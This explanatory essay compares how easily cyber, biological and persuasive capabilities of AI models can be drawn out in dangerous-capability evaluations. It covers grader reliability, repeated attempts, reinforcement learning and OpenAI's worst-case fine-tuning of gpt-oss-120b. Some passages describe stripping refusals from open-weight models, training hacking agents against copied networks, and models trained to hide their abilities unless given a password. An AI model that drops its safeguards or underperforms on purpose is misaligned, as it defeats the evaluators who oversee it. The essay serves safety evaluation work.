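# Why verifiable rewards make cyber capabilities easier to elicit than biological or persuasive ones

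## How evaluators draw out what a model can do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems, making a pathogen or manipulating people on a large scale. AI companies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests, and companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. To rule out a danger, an evaluator needs to know the most a model can do, because a determined attacker will not give up after one poor answer. If a company publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), an attacker can also retrain the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that tests of such a release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

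A model's first test score often falls well short of the most it can do. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 85 capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security exercises solved by finding a hidden string called the flag. The tasks came from a practice site for high-school students. The model solved 26 with a basic set-up and one try at each. Without retraining, it solved 79 when given more turns, more software, a planning step and five tries at each.

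In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed many improvements of this sort and estimated how much extra training compute would produce the same gain as each. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a similar range as a reason for testing models this way.

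*Elicitation* is the work evaluators do on a finished model to bring out the most it can do on a task. *Elicitation depth* is how much optimisation, in compute, training, search or expert time, went into a measured score. A low score from a shallow test may reflect a weak model or a weak effort, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. This makes it harder to compare risks between domains, because the depth an evaluator can reach depends partly on how easily someone can check the model's work. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, links the fast pace of AI in cyber operations to their taking place entirely online and to training that favours easily validated skills. Biological work, by contrast, requires materials and laboratories, and political influence requires an audience.

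### From a better prompt to a training run

Elicitation methods differ in how much grading they need. An *attempt* is one complete run of a model on a task (a "rollout" in technical papers), and a *grader* is the program, model or person that judges whether the attempt succeeded.

Of the elicitation methods, prompting depends least on a grader. The evaluator rewords the instructions, perhaps telling the model to reason before each action, then runs a handful of attempts and checks whether the results improve. The grader mostly confirms what the evaluator can see by reading the output. Persuasion is an exception, because reading a conversation doesn't show whether it changed someone's mind. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, needed an experiment with 12,988 people to compare two prompts on four models. Telling the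 models to argue from information cut GPT-4.1's effect on people's opinions from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points but slightly raised the effect of the other three, so a prompt that helps one model may hinder another.

Evaluators next give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter and a web browser. They again use the grader only to check whether the addition helped. When Turtayev and colleagues took the extra software packages away from their best agent, it solved 78 tasks instead of 81. In biology, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on web browsing because earlier work at OpenAI had found that it raised scores substantially.

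A *scaffold* is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control loop that turns a model into an agent, which can act, see the result and act again. Experts build scaffolds by reading failed attempts and fixing what went wrong. Turtayev and colleagues let their agent see its whole history and take 30 turns instead of 10. They also forced its output into a format that the software could read, and without that format the agent solved eight fewer tasks. Each redesign has to be tested on the tasks again, which takes at most 425 graded attempts for 85 tasks with up to five tries each. Because a person still diagnoses the failures, a slow or slightly inaccurate grader does limited damage.

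When a model gets repeated attempts, the grader affects what the model can achieve as well as what the evaluator knows about it. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier cyber evaluations that used between 3 and 30 attempts per task. An attacker who can check the result and start afresh after a failure can keep trying until an attempt works. Without such a check, the method becomes *best-of-n*, in which a selector picks one of n attempts, and the gain depends on the selector. On a benchmark of laboratory questions, *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from 59.2% for a single answer to 75.3% for the best of ten. The second figure assumes a selector that always recognises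 the best answer, which few novices could do.

*Scaffold search* replaces the expert who reads failed attempts with a program that proposes scaffolds, scores each on a set of development tasks and keeps the best. Wei and colleagues had the same model write the new scaffolds and solve the tasks. They ran every candidate five times on each of 54 CTFs, which is 270 graded attempts per candidate, or 2,700 for ten candidates. Only the grader's scores guide the search. Even with an exact check on each flag, the researchers found the average success rate a noisy guide, and scores fluctuated considerably as they rose.

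The remaining methods change the model. In *supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts*, evaluators use the grader to discard failures, then train the model to reproduce the successes. This can take little data. Wei and colleagues ran their agent once over the 54 development tasks and kept 33 successful attempts. Training on those raised its score on 36 tasks it had not seen. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, kept 9,270 persuasive conversations for the same purpose. Fine-tuning may need fewer grades than scaffold search, but each grading mistake does more harm, because the model learns to copy any failure graded as a success.

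*Reinforcement learning* uses the most grades by far. The model makes several attempts at the same task, the grader scores each, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the better ones more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes batches of 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 graded attempts per batch. The run's published timeline covers thirty batches, or about 750,000 graded attempts. Cybersecurity made up 4% of the tasks, and coding made up most of the rest. For the cyber tasks, Xiaomi used a *verifiable reward*, a training signal that a program computes by checking success, with no human or model judgement. According to the report, a reward that must score so many attempts has to be "accurate, deterministic, and cheap".

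Training can bring out abilities that prompting does not. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to give poor answers unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. In one coding experiment, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations recovered most of the ability, and so did reinforcement learning. The paper also warns that evaluators learn little from fine-tuning about what tools or a scaffold would add, so a thorough test combines several methods.

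### Three answers and their grades

In one practice task that Wei and colleagues used, the agent receives a public key and an encryption script and must break the encryption three times. A file holds the task description and the correct flag, but the software shows the agent only the description. The agent runs commands, writes code and submits a string through a checking tool, and a program compares that string with the stored flag. The attempt succeeds if they match, regardless of how the agent found the string.

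A laboratory answer takes a longer route. Sivakumar and colleagues work at Benchling, a company that makes software for laboratories, and built their questions from changes that scientists had made to published protocols. In a troubleshooting question, a routine experiment has gone wrong, and the model must name probable causes and a test or remedy. It replies in free text. A *model judge*, meaning a language model that grades open-ended answers, usually against a written rubric, then looks at one criterion at a time and awards 0, 1 or 2. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w*, and with *s* for the mark the score is

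score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ 2wᵢ

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, each marked out of 2, and an answer earns 2, 1 and 0. It scores (6 + 2 + 0) / 12, or 67%. Nobody runs the experiment to check whether the advice would have worked.

For persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adults in the UK through an online platform. Each participant rated a political opinion on a three-item scale from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, and then rated the opinion again on the same scale. The researchers subtracted the average final opinion of a control group, who had no persuasive conversation, from that of the people who had the conversation. A single conversation can't be graded reliably, because one person's shift might come from the model, from answering the same questions twice or from chance, and only the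 comparison between groups can separate these. The three experiments included 76,977 participants.

| | CTF flag | Laboratory answer | Conversation and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per grade | Close to nothing | A model call for each criterion, after experts have checked the rubric | A participant's paid time |
| Delay | Under a second | Seconds to minutes | Minutes per person, often weeks per study |
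| Main source of error | Broken tasks | Lenient or inconsistent judges | Chance differences between people |
| What the grade records | A solved puzzle | Good written advice | A change in stated opinion |

Errors in tasks marked by string comparison are easier to remove than errors made by a model judge. The comparison itself almost never goes wrong, but the task around it can be faulty. Wei and colleagues dropped 10 of 100 CTFs because servers had gone offline, files were missing or the flag was in an image that a text-only model could not process. An evaluator can find such faults once and remove them. Sivakumar and colleagues had a second model re-mark 20 of their judged tasks, and the two judges gave exactly the same mark 81.2% of the time. The second judge gave higher marks, by 5.7 points on average. The researchers report no significant difference between the judges, although their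 interval for the gap, 3.8 to 7.8 points, excludes zero. The gap also varied with the model being marked, from 2.5 points for one to 10.6 for another. Xiaomi's engineers rejected model judges for their cyber tasks because the same submission received different verdicts on different runs.

The problem with surveys is noise. Even with thousands of participants, Chen and colleagues could estimate one model's effect on the immigration question only to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. Their most and least persuasive models differed by 3.6 points on that question. Recruiting more participants would narrow the margin of error but cost more.

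The CTF and the laboratory question are both *proxy tasks*, safer or cheaper tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. A CTF usually has no defender and ends when the agent finds the flag. A *cyber range*, an emulated network in which an agent must chain many steps, is closer to a real attack, and a program can still grade it. Biology has no equally cheap next step. The better test there is an *uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, and its results can contradict those of the written proxy. CSIS describes one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial of 153 people in a real laboratory found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed the multi-stage work, though it tested models from mid-2025, which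 are now well behind the frontier.

The persuasion survey is the slowest of these graders, but in one respect it is the closest to the harm, because it measures whether real people change their minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, also records changes in behaviour, across nine experiments with 10,101 participants. But paid volunteers in a short session differ greatly from an electorate over a campaign. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some of their participants after a month, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. Studies of gradual persuasion in ordinary life would be more informative, but *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) predicts that they would face logistical and perhaps ethical obstacles.

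Wei and colleagues argue that cyber capabilities are unusually easy to elicit because cyber tasks have a built-in check that anyone with a little computing power can search and train against. But when Wallace and colleagues trained an open model with reinforcement learning, its biology scores rose far more than its cyber scores, which could suggest that refusals, missing tools and general skill limit results more than the grader does. One can also argue that biology and persuasion have usable reward signals too. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would persuade, then used it to choose what a chatbot said.

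## The view that automatic checking makes cyber the easiest domain to elicit

Wei and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They imagine an attacker who has an AI agent and some computing power, but no expert advice and no stronger model to learn from. They argue that this attacker can still improve the agent because, in cyber work, the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, success can pay very well, and the attacker can often start again from the same point after a failure.

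The argument depends mainly on success being easy to recognise. Someone who breaks a cipher can read the message, and someone who breaks into a database can open records that were closed before. Neither needs an expert to confirm the result. Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google, had made the same connection a year earlier. They wrote that bug-finding tasks can have solutions that software checks "automatically with absolute certainty", and advised making many independent attempts at each target. In their system, the agent signals that it has finished, and a separate program then tests whether the target crashed.

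Wei and colleagues go too far when they write that cyber tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". A flag proves the outcome but not how the agent reached it, as *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes graders that reject correct solutions because a software patch was incomplete. Still, assuming a perfect grader is a reasonable starting point for working out how much checking helps.

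Financial incentives matter because search and training cost money. Wei and colleagues estimate that ransomware victims pay attackers more than a billion dollars a year, and companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws. Some tests also use money to measure success. Anthropic's SCONE-bench scores agents by the dollar value of the funds they steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* describes a similar test on an isolated blockchain, where a program replays the agent's transactions to check the result. But financial incentives do little to distinguish cyber from other domains, since advertisers and political campaigns also spend heavily on persuasion.

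### Stateful and non-stateful environments

Wei and colleagues call an environment *non-stateful* if an attacker can reset it or run many identical copies of it. For example, an attacker can study a program file on their own computer and retry as often as the budget allows without anyone else noticing. In a *stateful* environment, the attacker can't undo the effects of earlier actions. Examples include a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords and a network that blocks an address after suspicious traffic.

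In their model, an attacker gets many attempts in a non-stateful environment but only one in a stateful environment, where the effects of a bad step also persist. So an attacker on a live network can't try fifty times and keep the attempt that worked, even with a perfect signal of success.

However, an attacker can prepare before attempting the real target. Wei and colleagues distinguish *deployment-time compute*, used on the real target, from *adaptation-time compute*, used to improve the agent beforehand. An attacker might gather information about a network, build a copy of it, and then train the agent or search for a better scaffold against the copy. The improved agent still gets only one attempt at the real network, but it is more likely to succeed. This approach takes more resources, and it works only as well as the copy matches the original. In their tests, eight hours of GPU time raised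 one agent's success rate by more than 40% over its baseline, and most of the risk at small compute budgets came from methods that need resets. They therefore recommend assessing environments that allow resets separately from those that don't.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes similar conditions for AI training in general. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says an AI can "practice" a task to the extent that the environment is resettable, efficient enough for many attempts, and able to reward each attempt automatically. Biology and persuasion tasks are hard to reset. A laboratory can start a fresh cell culture, but it must pay for the materials and wait for the cells to grow. A person who has heard an argument can't hear it for the first time again, so each new persuasion attempt needs a new participant.

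### What a grader adds to repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect grader spots any success. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task. It then has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty. The grader makes these rare successes usable by identifying them, without making the model any better. Without the grader, someone who picked one of the fifty attempts at random would be right only 5% of the time.

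Real gains from repeated attempts are smaller, because tasks differ in difficulty. Glazunov and Brand tested GPT-4 Turbo on a set of memory-corruption problems, after removing an unintended easy solution. It solved 32% with one attempt each, 51% with ten and 55% with twenty. If every attempt at every problem had a 32% chance of success, ten attempts would have solved 98% of them. Instead, the model solved the easier problems early, and further attempts went mostly to problems it could hardly solve.

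Now replace the perfect grader with a selector that makes mistakes. It accepts a correct attempt with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. The user keeps making attempts until the selector accepts one, then acts on it. Any single attempt has a chance *pt* of being correct and accepted, and a chance *(1 − p)f* of being wrong and accepted. The answer the user ends up with is therefore correct with probability

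pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make the selector more likely to accept something, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct, so the success rate levels off. With p = 5% and t = 90%, it levels off at 32% if the selector accepts one in ten wrong answers, and at 83% if it accepts one in a hundred.

A selector that overlooks correct answers only makes the user run more attempts, but one that accepts wrong answers sets a limit that more computing power cannot raise. This limit falls quickly as tasks get harder, as these illustrative figures show for t = 90%.

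| Success rate per attempt | Limit if f = 10% | Limit if f = 1% | Limit if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 47% |

A grader that accepts 1% of incorrect answers works quite well for a model that succeeds on one attempt in twenty. But if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, more than nine in ten accepted answers would be wrong. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities care most about tasks at the edge of what a model can do, where success is rare.

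Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in ordinary programming tasks. (Stroebl is also joint first author of the Princeton cyber paper.) They had models write many programs for each task, accepted those that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. By their figures, the standard tests accepted every correct program from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model and a quarter of the wrong ones. The formula gives a limit of 96% on easy tasks, where the model was right 87% of the time, and 37% on hard tasks, where it was right 13% of the time.

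Weaker models also did worse than a fixed value of *f* would suggest, because their wrong programs passed the standard tests more often than those of stronger models. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that a weak model often can't match one attempt by a strong model, however many attempts it makes. They also calculated that if using a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. An attacker who can easily check results does not face this trade-off, at least when a failed attempt does no harm.

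False acceptances are a particular problem in security work because real flaws are rare. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, compares the problem to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Only about 1% of those who test positive have the disease. Dolan-Gavitt works for XBOW, which builds AI hacking agents and so has a commercial interest in the answer. XBOW asks the agent for evidence of a flaw and checks it with ordinary code, rather than letting a language model decide whether the flaw is real. For some flaws, it plants a flag, as in a CTF, in a place that no outsider should be able to read.

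Graders of this kind let XBOW's agents attack many public software packages, trying each one 100 times for each of several types of flaw. By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues to report. Dolan-Gavitt adds that non-AI checks may become unnecessary, since models had recently earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly by checking their own work. If model judges become reliable enough in biology, *f* will fall there as well, and cyber will lose some of its advantage.

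The same reasoning applies to pass@k. The evaluator has the answer key and can find any successful attempt among the *k*, so the score measures an ability that people can use only if they can also recognise a success. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. On many problems the correct answer appeared only rarely, and choosing the most common answer, which needs no key, often missed it.

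A cyber attacker can usually check an attempt almost as well as an evaluator can, because access to the stolen file proves that the attack worked. A novice with fifty laboratory protocols, one of which would work, needs expertise, a working laboratory or a trustworthy model judge to identify it. So a pass@50 score in cyber is a fair estimate of what an attacker could do in a non-stateful environment, while the same score on biology questions may greatly overstate what a novice could do.

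### What a grader adds to training

Repeated attempts help with one task at a time. Training can raise *p* itself, and the arithmetic of the usual method, *group-relative reinforcement learning*, shows why it needs so many grades. The reward for an attempt is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attempt's *advantage* is that reward minus the average for its group, meaning all the attempts at the same task in that step:

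advantage = reward − group mean

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds. The mean reward is 1/16, or about 0.06, so the success has an advantage of 0.94 and each failure has −0.06. The model moves strongly towards the successful attempt and slightly away from the other fifteen. Many versions of this method, including the one in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group.

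If all 16 attempts fail, each reward equals the mean and each advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. The same happens if all 16 succeed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the all-failed group as the central problem, because the model has not yet produced anything worth reinforcing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 81% when p is 10%, but only 1.6%, or about one group in 63, when p is 0.1%.

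Even perfect, free automatic checking can't teach a model a task that it never solves, because reinforcement learning can build only on attempts that sometimes succeed. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. For this reason, they first had it imitate successful attempts by a stronger model.

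Even when one attempt in a group succeeds, it gives the model only a weak training signal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that such an update is noisy, because everything the model learns about succeeding comes from one attempt, which may have included useless steps or a lucky guess. The model learns more from tasks of medium difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026) finds that at least 80% of groups will contain both a success and a failure when the success rate is between about 18% and 82%. Those figures are consistent with groups of eight attempts. With groups of 16, the range widens to roughly 10% to 90%.

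A set of tasks can also be less useful than its average success rate suggests. If a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, its average is 10%, but no group of attempts contains both a success and a failure, so none provides a training signal. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that a mix of difficulties produces more such groups than the formula predicts from the average. In one logged run with groups of four, 69% of the groups provided no training signal.

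Engineers can get around this by grading more attempts. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system that discards tasks on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with tasks that had mixed results. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many attempts it takes, on average, to get both a success and a failure on a task. At a success rate of 10%, it takes about ten. The same calculation gives about 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Every attempt needs a grade, including the discarded ones, so inexpensive grading helps most on the hardest tasks.

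A large stock of gradable tasks also helps because it lets engineers choose problems that the model solves some of the time. Xiaomi trained its model to reproduce known software bugs partly because OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding bugs in open-source software, offers tens of thousands of confirmed examples. Normann and colleagues used software to generate practice machines with different passwords, file locations and weaknesses. Their program checked success by reading a random secret from a file that only an administrator could open.

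Grading errors affect training differently from selection. Random errors tend to cancel out over many groups, so training still moves the model in the right direction on average, but the average update is multiplied by *t − f*, which is 0.8 for a grader with t = 90% and f = 10%. The same errors would limit selection to 32% in the earlier example. On very hard tasks, though, random errors can outweigh the signal from real successes. If p = 0.1% and f = 1%, about 15% of groups of 16 will include a failure that the grader accepted, and only 1.6% will include a real success.

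Systematic mistakes are more harmful, because training amplifies them. If a model judge tends to score confident prose higher, the model being trained will learn to sound confident whether or not its advice works, and more attempts won't fix this. A program that compares two strings isn't affected by writing style, which is an advantage over a model judge, although an agent may still find a way to get the string that the designer didn't intend.

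### What a grader adds to scaffold search

Scaffold search needs fewer grades than reinforcement learning, but more than one might expect. Suppose a scaffold lets an agent solve 58% of tasks on average, and an evaluator runs it once on 54 tasks. (Wei and colleagues' unmodified agent scored 58%, but on a separate set of 36 tasks, so this combination is an illustration.) If all the tasks are equally hard, the standard error of the measured score is

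√(0.58 × 0.42 / 54) ≈ 0.067

or about 7 percentage points. The difference between two scaffolds has a standard error of 9.5 points, because both scores are uncertain. A new scaffold that is truly 5 points better will often come out behind.

Repeated runs reduce the noise slowly. An evaluator would need about 15 runs of each scaffold, or 810 graded attempts per scaffold, for a 5-point improvement to equal two standard errors. With the five runs that Wei and colleagues used, the standard error of the difference between two scaffolds is still more than 4 points. The real noise is somewhat lower, because an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others. Even so, the calculation helps explain why their search scores fluctuated as they rose.

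Choosing the best-scoring scaffold also introduces bias. If ten scaffolds were equally good and had five runs each, the highest score would on average be nearly 5 points above that scaffold's true level by luck alone. Reporting that score would overstate what the search achieved. A final test on fresh tasks avoids this bias but requires more attempts and grading.

All this assumes that the grades are correct. A model judge could be biased toward one scaffold's style of answer, and repeating the runs would not remove that bias. The gap between the scores from Benchling's two judges varied with the model being graded. If it varied as much between scaffolds, it would hide many of the improvements a search is meant to find.

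### What the grades would cost

A short training run might have 30 steps with 1,000 attempts per step, which is about the number of cyber attempts in each of Xiaomi's batches. If an expert needed 30 minutes to grade each attempt, grading the run would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, it would cost $1.5 million. The grading time and hourly rate are invented for illustration.

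In Normann and colleagues' run, a program graded the model's attempts. The version they chose had trained for 300 steps with batches of 80, so it had made at least 24,000 attempts. This stage of training took about 11.5 hours on four high-end GPUs. The researchers estimate that all the training, including the earlier imitation stage, cost $121. If experts had spent half an hour grading each attempt, they would have needed at least 12,000 hours.

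Slow grading delays training as well as adding to its cost, because each training step depends on the grades from the one before. An evaluator could hire a hundred experts and finish each step in the first example in five hours, but hiring more people would not speed up an experiment in which cells must grow. If each grade needed a two-week experiment, 30 steps would take 60 weeks, even if a laboratory could run each step's 1,000 experiments at once.

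Human checking can slow cyber work too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that early AI searches for bugs in the Firefox browser showed promise but raised too many false alarms to use at scale. That changed once agents could write and run test cases to check suspected bugs. The delay then came from people reviewing the reports. While Anthropic's staff validated and submitted their first Firefox vulnerability, their model found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla eventually encouraged them to send everything in bulk, even if they weren't sure a crash mattered for security. A program can confirm a crash at once, but judging whether an attacker could use it often takes longer.

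### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes the argument more generally in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku may take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. For other tasks, proposing an answer is easier than checking it. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily the result can be verified, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

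Wei names five properties that make a task easy to train on. People agree on what counts as a good solution, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks quality, and the reward distinguishes better solutions from worse ones. A capture-the-flag task has the first four. Real laboratory work is slow to check and usually can't be checked at scale, and checks of persuasion are very noisy.

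Cyber tasks often lack the fifth property, since an agent either finds the flag or does not. An attempt that fails at the last step earns the same reward as one that fails at the first, which is why all-failed groups are so common on hard tasks. Normann and colleagues wanted to reward partial progress but had no reliable way to check it across different kinds of weakness. Some cyber tasks do allow partial credit. *Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyse reports of cyber threats, uses program graders that give partial credit when a model's label for an attack technique is partly right.

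Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, and that nearly all of these were easy to check. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks, so we can't use it to judge how well AI would have done on them. The mechanisms behind the law are well founded because they follow from the arithmetic of selection and training. The claim of proportionality, however, is a slogan that nobody has verified by measurement, and it doesn't cover which tasks are solvable.

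Wei expects a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI far stronger on tasks that are easy to verify. On this view, cyber capabilities should be ahead of biological and persuasive ones, and evaluators should find it easier to measure how far ahead they are. The edge can move, however, because people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Someone who plants a flag in a hacking challenge can then grade every attempt with almost no effort, and experts who write an answer key for a set of biology questions get much the same benefit. But the key covers only questions that someone has already answered, and testing a new laboratory protocol still requires an experiment.

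## The view that other limits matter more than the grader

A grader can check a model's answer, but it can't supply what the model lacks. The model may refuse the task, lack a necessary fact, have the wrong software or lose track partway through a long task. If these obstacles usually hold scores down, easy grading gives cyber a smaller advantage than calculations of the gains from selection and training suggest.

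Refusals are the simplest case. Suppose a model agrees to attempt a task with probability *c* and succeeds with probability *s* when it tries. Then

success rate = c × s

If a model attempts 5% of the tasks it is given (c) and succeeds at 40% of those it attempts (s), it succeeds 2% of the time overall. An evaluator who removes the refusals raises that to 40%, a twentyfold gain, without teaching the model anything. The evaluator doesn't need to know which answers are correct, because anyone can recognise an open refusal. If the model never refused, the evaluator would have to improve *s*, and raising it from 40% to 50% might take a lot of training.

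The main evidence for this view is the August 2025 study in which OpenAI trained one of its own models for both domains.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a text-only reasoning model with about 117 billion parameters, and would be unable to recall them. Wallace and colleagues therefore fine-tuned private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out whether an attacker could raise the model to the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls High. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

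The researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, access to specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own software for training reasoning models, which few real attackers could match.

They also made a version that simply stopped refusing. It complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its score on a general science test. Comparing it with the released model and the specialised ones helps separate the effect of refusals from the effect of further training.

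For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser and gave it public and in-house question sets. They added laboratory protocols in which OpenAI's stronger o3 model had planted mistakes, because early experiments showed that the model was furthest from expert level at finding such mistakes. Multiple-choice questions and planted mistakes have known answers, so nobody had to run an experiment to reward the model. The four main tests were also written. The multiple-choice test was marked against an answer key, and model judges marked at least two of the others. OpenAI compared one judge's marks with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the judge and its rubric.

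For cyber, the model trained on 264 CTFs from high-school, collegiate and uncategorised sets. It had a command line, standard security software and a browser that blocked sites containing solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level CTFs for the final test and used a separate public set to decide when to stop training. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. OpenAI reports that the model made 16 attempts at each CTF and 30 at each range, and that the main score for both was pass@12.

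### Larger gains in biology than in cyber

| Test | Form of answer | Result after specialised training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on biological threats | Long written answer | Above the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | Multiple choice | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
| Mistakes in published protocols | Short written answer | Below a strong individual expert (54%) |
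| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | Short written answer | Below a strong individual expert (36.4%) |
| Professional CTFs | Flag | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Five cyber ranges | End state of the network | 0% without hints |

A "strong individual expert" here is one at the 80th percentile of the scientists who took the test.

The largest biology gain was on the long written questions. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer them, while the trained model passed the expert baseline. Refusals were rare on the other three tests. On the two tests of protocol debugging, the trained model stayed below expert level even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the trained model did about as well on these as o3, and three to five points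 better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open model, with browsing.

The cyber model came within three points of o3 on the professional CTFs, but its gain over the released model was too small to distinguish from chance. No model succeeded on the ranges without hints. The research paper implies that some attempts with hints succeeded, while OpenAI's model card reports that none did.

Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the cyber scores. They fine-tuned the model on successful attempts by an internal predecessor of o3, and they had the model propose several next actions and choose the best. They also looked at how much additional attempts would help. None of these methods raised the scores by more than four points.

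To estimate how far persistence alone could take an attacker, they fitted a curve to the scores on professional CTFs:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the success rate of one attempt, and *α* accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. When α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α were 0.5, 367 attempts would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts per task.

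Wallace and colleagues call this estimate naive. It extrapolates far beyond the data, by more than twentyfold if they fitted the curve to the 16 attempts per task that OpenAI describes. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every task, though some may be beyond it. The researchers think well-resourced attackers could make hundreds of attempts offline, for example when searching open-source code for flaws. On a live network, so many failures would probably expose the attacker.

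### Refusals, knowledge, tools and general skill

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and to browsing, neither of which helped in cyber. The released model had never refused a cyber test. The model trained with a browser still did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%, according to a model that classified the attempts.

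Most of the cyber failures the researchers saw had little to do with security. The model wasted time on long-running commands, misread the limits of its tools, ignored hints, and abandoned promising approaches to guess at an answer. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that further training on security tasks changed little.

Other work supports the point about refusals. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that attackers can remove refusals with little effort because the underlying abilities remain in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users can remove the safeguards of open-weight models far more easily than those of closed ones. In *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks, refusals hid models' abilities, and giving models tools raised scores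 overall. An evaluator who tests only the released version of a model can therefore badly underestimate its abilities, however good the grader is.

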